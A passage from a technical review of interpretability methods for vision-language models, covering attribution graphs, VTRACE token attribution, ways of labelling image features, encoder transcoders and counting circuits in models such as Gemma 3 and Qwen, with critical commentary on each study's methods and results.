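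The library therefore works backwards from the answer and keeps only the features that seem most influential so far. Yang and colleagues keep at most 7,500, the default given in PyPI's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, the library's package description. This reduces the table to about 56 million pairs of features. The limit would cover a third of the possible features for the 14 text tokens alone, but covers only 1.7 per cent when the picture is included. A limit that leaves out little in a short text prompt may therefore leave out much more in a picture, and Yang and colleagues do not report results for a higher limit.

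The other settings also match the defaults. The graph explains up to 10 candidate next tokens, or fewer if a smaller number already covers 95 per cent of the probability. The library can explain a logit difference instead of single tokens. Computing one graph for a simple question about an image took 20 minutes on a single H100.

### Pruning

Even 7,500 features are too many to inspect. To decide which to keep, the library first estimates each node's total influence on the answer, including influence through other nodes. It ignores the signs of the edges and scales those entering each node so that they add up to one. If $A$ is the resulting table, $A^2$ contains the influence through one intermediate node, $A^3$ through two, and so on. The total is

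$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. In the three-node example, if the "planet" feature supplies half of the input to the answer "Mars", the image feature's influence through it is 0.52 × 0.5 = 0.26.

The library ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones that together account for 80 per cent of the total. It then keeps the strongest edges that together account for 98 per cent. After this pruning, Yang and colleagues' graphs usually contained fewer than 2,000 features.

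The pruning threshold strongly affects the graph's size and completeness. For an acronym prompt in *Circuit Tracing*, keeping 95 per cent of the influence left 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87. Keeping 80 per cent left 55 nodes and reduced completeness to 0.70, because the score counts removed nodes as errors.

Pruning can remove image information that is spread over many patches, much as it can remove duplicate features. Suppose 20 text features each have 4 per cent of the total influence, and a rust-colour feature has 0.2 per cent at each of 100 patches. The text features alone reach the 80 per cent threshold, so the library drops all 100 image nodes, and the graph loses the picture's colour even though it accounts for a fifth of the influence. Keeping more nodes, or summing a feature's influence over all patches before pruning, would help detect this.

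### Grouping features

Researchers group the remaining features by hand into larger nodes, which *Circuit Tracing* calls supernodes. In its acronym example, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. It made sense to treat them as one because all three promoted the same later features, and only the word's first letter, D, mattered for the acronym.

Features can belong together because similar inputs activate them, they promote similar output tokens, or they have similar edges. Features in a group should generally support each other and push later nodes in the same direction. Automatic clustering, by decoder direction or by edges, could not produce all the groupings needed.

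Yang and colleagues also grouped features by hand, according to the concept they represent or their effect on the model. The edge between two groups is the sum of the edges between their members. If a feature at 60 patches contributes 0.02 at each, the group contributes 1.2, as much as the single image feature in the worked example. Grouping can therefore reveal widely distributed visual information, unless pruning has already removed it.

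The sum can also hide large contributions of opposite sign. If one member contributes +0.9 and another −0.8, the group appears to contribute only 0.1. Analysts should check the individual edges before they dismiss a weak connection.

The finished circuit depends on many such judgements. *Circuit Tracing* deliberately does not measure how much of the behaviour its simplified diagrams explain, since they often omit necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that mark a prompt as a maths problem. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the manual work makes it hard to evaluate their circuits quantitatively. They also had to find out what each feature represents before grouping them, and collecting the examples for about 1,000 features took 20 H100 hours, 60 times as long as computing a graph.

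### Answers of several tokens

An attribution graph explains only the next token. "Sea otter" takes two tokens in Gemma 3, so Yang and colleagues needed two graphs, one for "sea" and another for "otter" with "sea" already in the prompt.

The two graphs do not connect automatically. In the second, "sea" is a text embedding, so no edge leads into it, even though the model wrote the word because of the image. Features at its position can still receive information from the image through attention, but to see why the model chose "sea", a researcher has to go back to the first graph.

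Many vision-language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Each token needs its own graph, so at 20 minutes per graph, a 200-token response would take about 67 hours on one H100. This excludes the time to interpret the features and the extra time for later graphs, which have longer inputs. Someone would then have to link the 200 graphs by hand.

### Direct and indirect paths between tokens

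Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, avoid most of this work by using whole tokens instead of features. Their method, VTRACE, scores each image and prompt token by how much it contributed to a response, including indirectly through the words the model wrote along the way.

The model first writes its reasoning and answer, which then stay fixed. From one further run over the whole sequence, VTRACE builds a table $W$ with a score for each pair of tokens:

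$$W_{ij} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{\left[\sum_h \alpha_{ji}^{(\ell,h)}\; \tilde{f}_i^{(\ell,h)} \cdot \Delta_j^{(\ell)}\right]_+}{\lVert \Delta_j^{(\ell)} \rVert}, \qquad i < j$$

- $i$ is the earlier token and $j$ the later one.
- $\alpha_{ji}^{(\ell,h)}$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to token $i$ from token $j$.
- $\tilde{f}_i^{(\ell,h)}$ is the vector that the head would copy from token $i$, minus the average of these vectors over all input tokens of the same kind, image or text.
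- $\Delta_j^{(\ell)}$ is everything that attention adds at token $j$ in that layer.
- The brackets with the plus sign turn negative values into zero.
- $L$ is the number of layers.

A token gets a high score if a later token attends to it and its contribution points in the same direction as the overall update. Subtracting the average removes what all image patches share and leaves what is specific to each patch.

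VTRACE then divides $W$ by its largest entry to get $\widehat{W}$, and adds up all the paths. Take three tokens from a response: an image patch, a word in the reasoning and the answer. The patch contributes 0.1 directly to the answer and 0.6 to the word, and the word contributes 0.5 to the answer. With rows for the source and columns for the receiver,

$$\widehat{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.6 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \widehat{W}^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0.3 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

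The patch's total contribution is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4, and three quarters of it is indirect. For longer sequences, VTRACE uses the same formula as the library's influence table, $(I - \widehat{W})^{-1} - I$, but scales the values differently. In an attribution graph, the edges into each node add up to one, so the results are shares. VTRACE scales the whole table by a single number, so a long response with many intermediate words can produce sums well above one, and only the ranking of tokens has a clear meaning.

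A token's final score is its total contribution to the response multiplied by one plus everything it received from earlier tokens. If a question word passes on information from the picture, its score therefore includes that information. Yuan and colleagues put the picture before the question, so this scoring favours text.

The method also assumes that information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, which guarantees that the sum over paths has a finite number of terms. This holds in the tested Qwen and InternVL models. Gemma 3's image tokens attend in both directions, so VTRACE would have to ignore half of those connections or use a different formula.

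### Correcting the balance between image and text

Text tokens tend to get much higher scores than image tokens. In one analysis by Yuan and colleagues, the image received 0.7 per cent of the credit for an answer when they counted only direct contributions, and 8.5 per cent when they added all indirect paths. They adjust the balance according to how much the model depends on each source. To measure this, they replace the image tokens, the prompt's text tokens or both with padding and record how far the log-probability of the response falls.

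Suppose it falls by 2 without the image, by 5 without the text and by 8 without both. The combined loss is 1 more than the sum of the separate losses, and the correction splits this difference equally between image and text. The image then accounts for 2.5 of the 8 points, or 31 per cent, and the text for 5.5. VTRACE multiplies all image scores by a single factor so that they make up 31 per cent of the total. The ranking within each type of token stays the same.

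### Results on six benchmarks

Yuan and colleagues compared VTRACE with seven other methods on six collections of visual reasoning questions. To test each method's ranking of the tokens, they removed the highest-ranked tokens first, in up to 20 steps, by blurring image patches and replacing words with padding. A good ranking makes the probability of the original response fall quickly, which gives a low deletion score. They also started with everything removed and restored tokens in the same order, a test in which a good ranking gives a high insertion score. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, with VTRACE first and the best competing method second.

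| Benchmark | Image only, insertion | Image only, deletion | Image and text, insertion | Image and text, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar | 0.600 / 0.563 | 0.352 / 0.384 | 0.581 / 0.554 | 0.180 / 0.204 |
| MathVista | 0.662 / 0.600 | 0.311 / 0.354 | 0.647 / 0.574 | 0.178 / 0.241 |
| MMMU | 0.665 / 0.627 | 0.379 / 0.417 | 0.660 / 0.629 | 0.159 / 0.178 |
| MMMU-Pro | 0.645 / 0.604 | 0.378 / 0.413 | 0.619 / 0.584 | 0.181 / 0.212 |
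| MathVerse | 0.684 / 0.644 | 0.296 / 0.341 | 0.606 / 0.568 | 0.187 / 0.241 |
| VisualPuzzles | 0.557 / 0.531 | 0.309 / 0.324 | 0.571 / 0.530 | 0.207 / 0.255 |

VTRACE did better in all 24 comparisons. With image and text tokens ranked together, its average insertion score was 7.1 per cent higher and its deletion score 18 per cent lower than the best alternatives. It also did better in most comparisons on three other models. One exception was on InternVL3.5-8B, where a much simpler method that multiplies attention weights through the layers had a slightly better insertion score for the images in VisualPuzzles.

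Most of the advantage comes from the indirect paths. Removing them lowered the insertion score for image and text together from 0.610 to 0.470, while removing the correction between image and text lowered it only to 0.602. The correction's small gain is partly a result of the test's design, because both the correction and the test use the drop in the response's probability when tokens are missing.

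In a photograph of a police officer, the patch with the officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 by direct contribution. It ranked 51st when Yuan and colleagues followed only the strongest path, and second when they included all paths, which ran through words such as "wearing" and "badge".

They also used the scores in training. Qwen3-VL-4B averaged 64.0 per cent on eight benchmarks after ordinary reinforcement learning and 65.3 per cent when training gave extra weight to the 40 per cent of response tokens with the highest scores. They did not compare this with giving extra weight to randomly chosen tokens, so the scores themselves may not explain the improvement.

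### What token scores leave out

The cap patch could score highly either because the model recognised a police cap or because it associated a dark shape on a head with uniforms. VTRACE averages over layers and leaves out the MLP blocks' own computations, so its scores don't show which of these led to the answer. An attribution graph might show this if the features at that patch are clear enough.

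Multiplying scores along a path also assumes that a word passes on what it received. In the three-token example, the word may have taken the cap's colour from the patch but contributed only grammar to the answer, and the patch would still get 0.3 for the indirect path. Paths between features are less prone to this error because each node represents something more specific than a whole token.

VTRACE also holds the response fixed in both scoring and testing. It can detect that the position of "badge" received information from the picture, but not whether a different picture would have led the model to write another word there. Showing this requires separately explaining why the model chose the word, as with "sea" and "otter".

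The two methods could still work well together. In timing tests by Yuan and colleagues, VTRACE scored a complete response in about 0.26 seconds. Researchers could therefore use it to find the few words in a long chain of reasoning that depend most on the picture, then compute attribution graphs only for those words.

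## Tracing image features back to the picture

Researchers need to know what each feature in a graph represents before they can group the features. This is hardest at image tokens, which have no words attached. Yang and colleagues call feature activations there "opaque".

The position where a feature is most active can also be misleading. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) describes a feature in the image encoder CLIP ViT-L/14, named "Despair", that was most active at a patch of floor, although spilled pills elsewhere in the picture had caused it to fire. Han, Kim and Kwak checked 100 features in each layer by eye and found that mismatches like this were rare before layer 9 and most common at layer 22, where they affected about 14 per cent of the features. The problem could well be worse in Gemma 3, whose decoder mixes the image tokens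 further.

### Finding pictures that activate a feature

Researchers usually name a feature by collecting the inputs that activate it most and looking for what they have in common. Yang and colleagues searched 28,000 pictures and 10,000 text passages for these inputs. At their rate of about 20 H100 hours per 1,000 features, describing all 5.6 million features in their transcoders would take about 111,000 H100 hours. One large run would probably take fewer hours per feature, because many features could share each pass of the model. The team therefore described only the features that appeared in a graph.

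A whole picture may reveal little about a feature that activates on one small patch. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that this is common in the early layers of image encoders, and shows the most activating patches instead. Cropping to a patch works if the content of that patch caused the activation. This is reasonable to assume early in an encoder, but not in Gemma 3's decoder, because the encoder has already mixed information between patches before the decoder's first layer.

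Yang and colleagues also added sets of 20 to 100 pictures related to the one they were tracing. For a picture of a sea otter, they judged that 30 more sea otter pictures made the features much easier to interpret, and adding them took almost no extra work. But if every added picture shows a sea otter, a feature for wet brown fur will look like a sea otter feature. Adding pictures of seals, beavers and wet dogs would help to tell the two kinds of feature apart.

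Software can do some of the naming. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, had GPT-5-nano list what was visible in each of a large set of icons, then correlated each feature's activation with the presence of each listed concept. To label a feature for a given icon, they kept up to ten of the best-correlated concepts present in that icon. They also automatically sorted the labels into four types, such as colours and shapes, objects, and written text. The automatic type matched the human annotators' choice for 84.6 per cent of the 319 labels on whose type most annotators agreed.

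This check covers the type of label, not whether the label describes the feature. The method removes anything that is not in the icon, so a wrong label can still look plausible. For example, a feature labeled "fire" may respond only to red, even if fire is visible in its icon.

### From an image token to a region

To find which part of the picture an image token represents, Yang and colleagues used attention rollout, which combines the encoder's attention weights across layers:

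1. Take the attention matrices of the last $K$ encoder layers. Each row shows how one patch divides its attention among all the patches.
2. In each layer, keep the heads with the most concentrated attention and average their matrices.
3. Add the identity matrix, because the residual stream carries each patch's own vector forward, and rescale every row to sum to one. Call the result $\tilde{A}^{(\ell)}$.
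4. Multiply the matrices to combine the layers.
5. Pool the result to the grid of image tokens and enlarge each token's row into a heat map over the picture.

The order of multiplication matters. Since each row belongs to the patch that receives information, the last layer has to come first:

$$R = \tilde{A}^{(L)}\,\tilde{A}^{(L-1)} \cdots \tilde{A}^{(L-K+1)}$$

Suppose there are two patches and two layers, with

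$$\tilde{A}^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \tilde{A}^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first row of $\tilde{A}^{(2)}\tilde{A}^{(1)}$ is (0.6, 0.4), so the first output vector comes mostly from the first patch. If the matrices are multiplied in the opposite order, the row is (0.42, 0.58), and the second patch seems to matter more. Yang and colleagues use the opposite order in their formula. If their code does too, this could explain some of the poor maps.

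They acknowledge that the maps can be hard to read and "sometimes fail to localize relevant regions". Even with the right order, rollout has serious limits. Like any attention map, it ignores what the heads copied, and it leaves out the MLP blocks. It also stops at the end of the encoder and produces one map per image token, so a "rust colour" feature and a "round" feature at the same token get the same map. Rollout takes little compute, though. The maps for all 28,000 pictures took about two H100 hours to compute and 2 terabytes to store.

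Han and colleagues instead start from the feature and trace its activation back through the encoder to the input patches. They tested the resulting maps by starting with a blank image and adding patches in order of importance. The feature's activation recovered faster than when they added patches in order of how active the feature was at each one. Researchers could apply the same approach to a decoder feature by continuing the calculation back through the decoder's earlier layers and into the encoder. This would take a forward and a backward pass for each feature and picture.

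Researchers can also change the feature and see how the picture changes. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) shifts the encoder's patch vectors along a feature's direction and uses a separate network to turn them back into an image. The change in the image may help researchers name the feature, but some of the details could come from the image-generating network instead.

Damianos and colleagues mapped image tokens directly to their squares in the picture and zeroed the ten patches with the highest attribution scores. As a control, they paired unrelated photographs with questions such as "What is 20 + 30?" Zeroing the top patches then left the answer's probability almost unchanged. The model ignored the irrelevant picture, as it should, but this is a weak test of the attribution maps because zeroing any other ten patches would probably have had just as little effect.

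### Reading image tokens as words

The logit lens uses the decoder's output matrix to translate a vector into words, and it needs no example pictures. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it patch by patch to show where a model represents a word such as "cat".

The results can be poor even in late layers. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) found that image patches in layers 26–28 often produced commas and words such as "a" and "in". After it removed a component associated with text in general, the same patches produced "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck". In heat maps for a single word, a vector three times as long gives scores three times as large, so a few very long vectors can dominate the map. *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models* (2026) prevents this by comparing angles.

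A more basic difficulty is that the output matrix predicts the next word. For example, in *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), the logit lens returned "potato" for a picture containing the written word "couch".

LatentLens compares image tokens with words in context. Krojer and colleagues ran about 3 million picture captions through the language model and stored the vectors of the captions' words at eight layers. For each image token, they found the most similar stored vectors. For instance, a patch of a clock tower matched "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks".

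GPT-5 judged whether at least one of the five best matches for each image token fitted the picture. Across 15 vision-language models, at least one did for 68 per cent of image tokens with LatentLens, 24 per cent with the logit lens, and 32 per cent when the tokens were compared with the model's input vocabulary. GPT-5's judgements agreed substantially with people's on 1,020 examples (Cohen's kappa 0.68).

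The 68 per cent figure probably overstates how often a match describes what is in a particular patch. A match also counted if it described something elsewhere in the picture, and words from picture captions are likely to fit many pictures by chance. Results ranged from 86 per cent for Molmo-7B to 33–35 per cent for two models with over 30 billion parameters. Gemma 3 was not among the 15 models.

Krojer and colleagues also found that image tokens entering the decoder most resemble text vectors from its middle layers, often layers 8 to 16. This may explain why Nikankin and colleagues, who compared vectors only within the same layer, found little resemblance between image and text vectors in the early layers.

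None of these readings shows that the model uses the word it returns, and Krojer and colleagues say they did not study this. The readings also describe a token's whole vector, but interpreting a circuit requires names for individual features. Applying the logit lens to a feature's decoder direction gives the words that the feature directly promotes. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* found this method most informative in late layers.

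### Transcoders inside the encoder

Researchers can also train transcoders on the encoder itself. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained them on two 12-layer CLIP encoders, using dictionaries 16 times the width of the model and 128 active features per token. The cross-layer transcoders explained an average of 85 to 95 per cent of the variance in the MLP outputs, depending on the encoder, pictures and sparsity method.

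They then replaced the MLP outputs and measured how accurately CLIP still classified pictures. CLIP classifies from a separate summary token, [CLS], not directly from the patches. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the version with larger patches.

| Pictures | Original | [CLS] only, all layers | All tokens, last 5 layers | All tokens, all layers | Same, with separate transcoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
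| CIFAR-100 | 61.65 | 61.74 | 62.08 | 51.12 | 53.89 |
| COCO | 43.12 | 43.36 | 43.10 | 39.12 | 39.54 |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.42 | 80.86 | 80.44 | 68.90 | 70.10 |

Replacing the outputs only at [CLS] did no harm, but the original MLP blocks still processed every patch. Gemma 3's decoder receives the patch vectors, so the results from replacing outputs at all tokens are more relevant. In that test, scores fell by 4 to 12 points when Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced every layer, because errors in the early layers carried through to the later ones. Gemma 3's encoder has more than twice as many layers in which errors can build up.

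The cross-layer design did not help here either, as separate transcoders kept slightly more accuracy on all three sets of pictures. Chatzoudis and colleagues also found that at patch tokens, each layer's output was reconstructed mostly from features in that same layer, while at [CLS] it was reconstructed from features in many layers. Separate transcoders may therefore be adequate for patches. As in the decoder, adding error nodes to an attribution graph could restore the lost accuracy, but more of the graph's paths would then end at those nodes.

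Ding and colleagues traced circuits through separate transcoders in CLIP. For an icon meaning "angry", they found paths from colours and shapes through concepts such as fire to the abstract word. When they added strong noise to features carrying half of the traced influence, the probability of the right word fell about sevenfold, while the same noise on random features had almost no effect. However, they allowed 1,024 active features per layer in a model whose vectors have 768 numbers. This makes the MLP outputs easier to reconstruct but the features less sparse, and probably harder to interpret individually.

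### Circuits of heads and MLP blocks in the encoder

In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) traced the connections between whole attention heads and MLP blocks in two image encoders, an OpenCLIP model and a ViT-B trained to classify photographs. The resulting circuits show which of these components send information to which others.

For each class, such as zebras, they took 128 photographs that the model classified correctly and made counterfactuals by cutting out the animal and filling the gap with plausible background. They then tested the connections one at a time. If $u$ sends $r_u(x)$ to part $v$ on the original photograph and $r_u(\tilde{x})$ on the edited one, the input to $v$ is

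$$\text{in}_v = \sum_u \left[\, i_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1 - i_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde{x}) \,\right]$$

where $i_{uv}$ is 1 for a connection in the circuit and 0 for one outside it. If switching a connection to 0 barely changed the score for "zebra", they left it out.

To limit the number of tests, they treated all the heads in a layer as having a single shared input. In an encoder with 12 layers of 12 heads, that leaves about 2,000 connections. Their circuits kept near-perfect accuracy on ViT-B with fewer than 10 per cent of these, or under about 200 connections. Circuits from the integrated-gradients method of Hanna and colleagues needed about ten times as many for similar accuracy.

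Żukowska and colleagues measured this accuracy only on pictures of the target class, so a circuit that always output "zebra" would score 100 per cent. They also report that combined circuits for two classes can distinguish them, which is better evidence that the circuits carry information about the object.

Circuits found for the same class using different samples of photographs shared 60 to 80 per cent of their combined connections. Żukowska and colleagues attribute the differences to redundancy in the model, but uncertainty in the search could also cause them. Circuits for related classes, such as two breeds of corgi, shared more connections than circuits for unrelated classes.

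Their strongest evidence comes from pictures with a misleading word written on them. They found the circuits in OpenCLIP through which such words mislead the model, and suppressed the activation directions linked to the written word. With large text, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.1 to 2.8 per cent. Accuracy on the altered pictures rose from 34.7 to 50.0 per cent, while accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 57.0 to 55.8 per cent. Suppressing random circuits of the same size did not have this effect.

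These circuits do not distinguish between patches, and they end in a class score, which Gemma 3's encoder does not produce. Researchers could join an encoder circuit to a decoder graph by using a decoder feature's activation as the target instead of a class score. Testing every connection would also take longer, since an encoder with 27 layers has nearly five times as many connections as one with 12, even with the same number of heads per layer.

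### Did the error begin in the encoder?

A decoder graph can sometimes rule out the encoder as the source of an error. If a feature that reliably detects the correct fact is active at the image tokens, the encoder must have passed on the information, and the error arose later.

Failing to find a feature is much weaker evidence than finding one. Yang and colleagues lean towards attributing the error to the encoder when Gemma counts five fingers on a six-fingered hand, partly because they found no feature for six in the graph. But the transcoder may never have learned that feature, pruning may have removed it, or the information may be in an error node.

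In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) used probes to estimate how often a model's image tokens contain the right information but the model fails to use it. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in photographs. When a model answered wrongly, they checked whether the logit lens, applied to its image tokens, ranked the object and the correct property above the alternatives. It did so in 84.4 per cent of LLaVA's errors and 70.0 per cent of Qwen's.

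Since a probe can be wrong, they also calculated a lower bound:

$$\text{share of errors with unused evidence} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{P(\text{probe finds nothing in the original})}{P(\text{probe finds nothing in a degraded version})}$$

If the probe finds nothing in 20 per cent of the original pictures and in 80 per cent after blurring the object, the bound is 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75 per cent. The actual bounds were 77.5 per cent for LLaVA and 61.0 per cent for Qwen. They depend on the assumption that blurring is a conservative stand-in for missing evidence.

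The probe also had an easier task than the model, because Veikherman and colleagues told it where the object was. Some of the "unused" evidence may be evidence that the model could not locate. When they increased the model's attention to the object, they corrected errors where the probe had detected the evidence twice as often as other errors, which suggests that the distinction is useful. But their results do not cover counting, and a negative result from the probe would not show whether the information was lost in the encoder or on the way to the decoder.

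A test for the six-finger error could start with pairs of pictures that differ only in whether a hand has five or six fingers. Researchers would train probes to tell the two apart using the encoder's 4,096 patch vectors, the 256 image tokens, and the image positions in later decoder layers, then test them on different hands. If a flexible probe with plenty of training data failed on the patch vectors, the encoder would be the likely cause. If it succeeded on the patch vectors but failed on the image tokens, pooling or projection probably lost the information.

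If the probe also worked on the image tokens, the next step would be to strengthen the difference between five and six fingers in those tokens and run the decoder again. If the answer changed to "six", and a random change of the same size did not have that effect, this would suggest that the encoder's signal was present but too weak. If the answer stayed at "five", the fault would more likely be in the decoder.

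## Circuits for counting and arithmetic

Counting is well suited to circuit tracing because the answer is a single token, software can draw as many pictures as needed, and adding a dot changes the answer while leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) used such pictures to find the attention heads that Qwen2.5-VL-7B uses to count. Yang and colleagues instead drew attribution graphs of how Gemma 3 processes individual pictures, including one of a written sum and one of a hand with six fingers.

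### Following the count through the layers

Che and colleagues divided a white square into a 12 × 12 grid and drew a black dot in the centre of one to ten cells. Each cell is 28 × 28 pixels, the area covered by one of Qwen's image tokens, so no dot is split between tokens. Qwen counted the dots correctly in 76.1 per cent of the pictures and was off by at most one in 96.2 per cent.

They then made 100 pairs of pictures with different counts, for example three dots and five dots, but otherwise the same layout. They patched one group of tokens at a time and recorded how often the answer changed to the other picture's count.

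Patching the image tokens had a strong, stable effect until about layer 15 of 28. The effect then dropped sharply, while the effect of patching the last prompt token, which marks the start of the model's reply, rose to a peak at layer 23. Patching the question made almost no difference. Che and colleagues conclude that the count passes directly from the image tokens to the last prompt token in layers 15–22. Salazar and colleagues found the same direct route for recognising shapes in a newer Qwen model.

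The logit lens gave a compatible result. At the last prompt token, the correct number began to appear among the ten most probable words between layers 19 and 26, and ranked first by layer 27.

InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B showed the same handover from the image tokens to the last prompt token. In LLaVA-1.5-7B the image tokens also lost their effect, but the last prompt token did not take over. Che and colleagues suggest that LLaVA never fully developed this part of the circuit. It counted the dots correctly in only 24 per cent of the pictures, so it may have done little counting that could be traced.

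The high rate in the early layers means only that the model still depends on the picture, not that the image tokens already contain a number.

### The heads that matter

To find the heads involved, Che and colleagues patched the output of one head at a time and measured the change in the logit difference. Of the model's 784 heads, 43 (5.5 per cent) scored above their threshold of 0.05.

The list of the top 20 heads does not fit the count of 43 very well. The 20th head scores 0.054, so 23 more heads would have to score between 0.050 and 0.054. According to the caption, the list's scores come from ablation, so the count may be based on a different measure.

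All of the top 20 are in layers 16–26, and the top three are neighbours in layer 26. These scores show that a head matters, but not what it contributes, so Che and colleagues developed a method called HeadLens to translate each head's output into words:

$$w_h = W_O^{(h)} z_h, \qquad \text{scores}_h = U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell\, w_h + b_\ell)$$

- $z_h$ is the mix of value vectors that head $h$ has collected, 128 numbers in this model.
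- $W_O^{(h)}$ is the head's own part of the layer's output matrix, which turns $z_h$ into $w_h$, the vector of 3,584 numbers that the head adds to the residual stream.
- $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ are a matrix and a constant vector that translate the attention output of layer $\ell$ into the form used at the end of the model.
- $\text{norm}$ and $U$ are the model's own final normalisation and output matrix, which give a score for each word in the vocabulary.

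For HeadLens, Che and colleagues trained $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ on the combined output of all 28 heads in a layer, so that the decoded words matched the model's final prediction. They then applied the same translation to each head separately. An older method, AttentionLens, trains a separate translation for every head, so a translation can learn the right answer even if its head adds nothing useful to the residual stream. Averaged across heads, the decoded word matched the model's answer 40.5 per cent of the time with AttentionLens and 15.7 per cent with HeadLens. Both methods identified the same three heads in layer 26.

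HeadLens has its own weakness, because its normalisation removes differences in strength between heads. If $A_\ell$ leaves vectors unchanged and $b_\ell$ is zero, a head that writes (3, 4) and a head that writes (0.03, 0.04) produce the same words. If $b_\ell$ is not zero, the words for a very weak head come mostly from $b_\ell$, which is the same for every head in the layer. A clear list of words is therefore not evidence that a head has much effect.

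### Four kinds of head

Che and colleagues combined the importance scores, attention patterns and decoded words to describe four kinds of head:

- Visual grounding heads, mostly in layer 1, attend to the objects and decode to words for colours and shapes.
- Cross-modal routing heads, mostly in layers 18–24, attend to the picture and bring information about the count to the text.
- Counting aggregation heads, in the late layers, attend mainly to text and decode to the final number.
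- Two awareness heads seem to respond to whether there is any object at all and to how hard the counting is.

The evidence is strongest for the aggregation heads. The table lists six of the top 20 heads and the share of pictures for which HeadLens returned the correct number.

| Head | Importance | Attention on picture | Correct number in top ten | Correct number first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 26, head 26 | 0.80 | 3% | 83% | 55% |
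| Layer 26, head 25 | 0.72 | 31% | 92% | 77% |
| Layer 18, head 10 | 0.52 | 94% | 13% | 3% |
| Layer 16, head 1 | 0.39 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Layer 22, head 13 | 0.29 | 54% | 68% | 48% |
| Layer 19, head 23 | 0.15 | 54% | 30% | 14% |

Head 26 in layer 26 hardly attends to the image, but its output often decodes to the right number. Patching the question tokens had almost no effect, so the number it uses is probably already at the last prompt token. If so, the head may do more to strengthen an existing count than to aggregate information.

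The routing heads are harder to interpret. Che and colleagues define them partly by the number words in their output, but state in the appendix that they do not directly encode numbers. Nine of the top 20 heads give more than half of their attention to the picture, and for seven of these the correct number is among the top ten words for only 7 to 13 per cent of pictures. A fixed list containing a single number from one to ten would score 10 per cent. The output of these heads affects the count, but HeadLens does not reveal a number in it. The model may convert this output into a number later, perhaps in the MLP blocks, which Che and colleagues did not patch.

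No head from layer 1 is in the top 20, so the evidence for the visual grounding heads comes from attention and decoded words. The roles given to the awareness heads are largely based on the same kinds of evidence. Head 19 in layer 23 has a high importance score, but it is labeled a difficulty detector because of decoded words such as "unnecessary" for one dot and the Chinese for "impossible" for larger numbers.

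Che and colleagues did not test the connections between heads either, because they consider it impractical to isolate a complete circuit in a model of this size. Their circuit is therefore a list of heads with proposed roles.

### Does better counting confirm the circuit?

Che and colleagues also used the circuit to improve the model. They fine-tuned the model on 8,000 pictures of dots and coloured polygons, and added a training loss that pushed attention in layers 2 and 18–22 towards the objects. Finally, they sharpened the attention of the counting heads and apparently strengthened the heads' output. The table gives accuracy in per cent after each step.

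| Version | SynReal | PixMo-Count | MMMU | RealWorldQA | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73.48 | 58.79 | 54.89 | 61.96 | 57.30 |
| Fine-tuning only | 79.78 | 61.67 | 56.00 | 63.14 | 58.10 |
| With attention loss | 82.34 | 63.32 | 56.11 | 64.05 | 58.20 |
| With adjusted heads as well | 84.83 | 64.15 | 56.33 | 64.14 | 58.30 |

SynReal contains realistic generated pictures of objects such as cats and cars, while PixMo-Count contains real photographs. The other three are general tests of visual reasoning. Fine-tuning alone, without using the circuit, produced 6.3 of the 11.4 points gained on SynReal and 1.03 of the 1.54 points gained on average on the three general tests, or about two thirds of that average gain.

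The remaining 5 points on SynReal correspond to about nine of its 180 pictures. Scores on PixMo-Count also improved by 2.5 points beyond fine-tuning, so the extra steps probably help. But none of the published comparisons includes sharpening randomly chosen heads, which would show whether the gain depends on choosing the counting heads.

The description of the sharpening step also seems incomplete. As described, the step multiplies a head's match scores by 1.2 times the head's importance. The highest importance listed is 0.80, so the largest multiplier would be 0.96, and a multiplier below 1 spreads attention out. Che and colleagues presumably rescaled the importance scores first.

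Even a clear benefit would be indirect evidence, because training with an attention loss that favours the objects may give the model a new way of counting. In the original model, head 10 in layer 18 gives 94 per cent of its attention to the image, but only 13 per cent of that falls on the dots.

The improvement seems to be more than memorisation. In a separate test, Che and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on one to ten objects, and its accuracy on pictures with 11 to 20 dots rose from 35.0 to 48.2 per cent.

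Training Qwen2.5-VL to name colours and shapes lowered its average on the general tests by 0.3 points. So the gain from training on counting is probably not a general effect of training on simple pictures with one-word answers. The comparison is not exact, though, because the colour and shape training used fewer pictures and different fine-tuning settings.

### Heads shared between tasks

To explain why training on counting improves performance on other tasks, Che and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average and listed, for each task, the 20 heads whose replacement reduced performance on that task the most. They compared the lists using Jaccard similarity (intersection over union). The similarity between counting and the tasks that need more reasoning was above one third.

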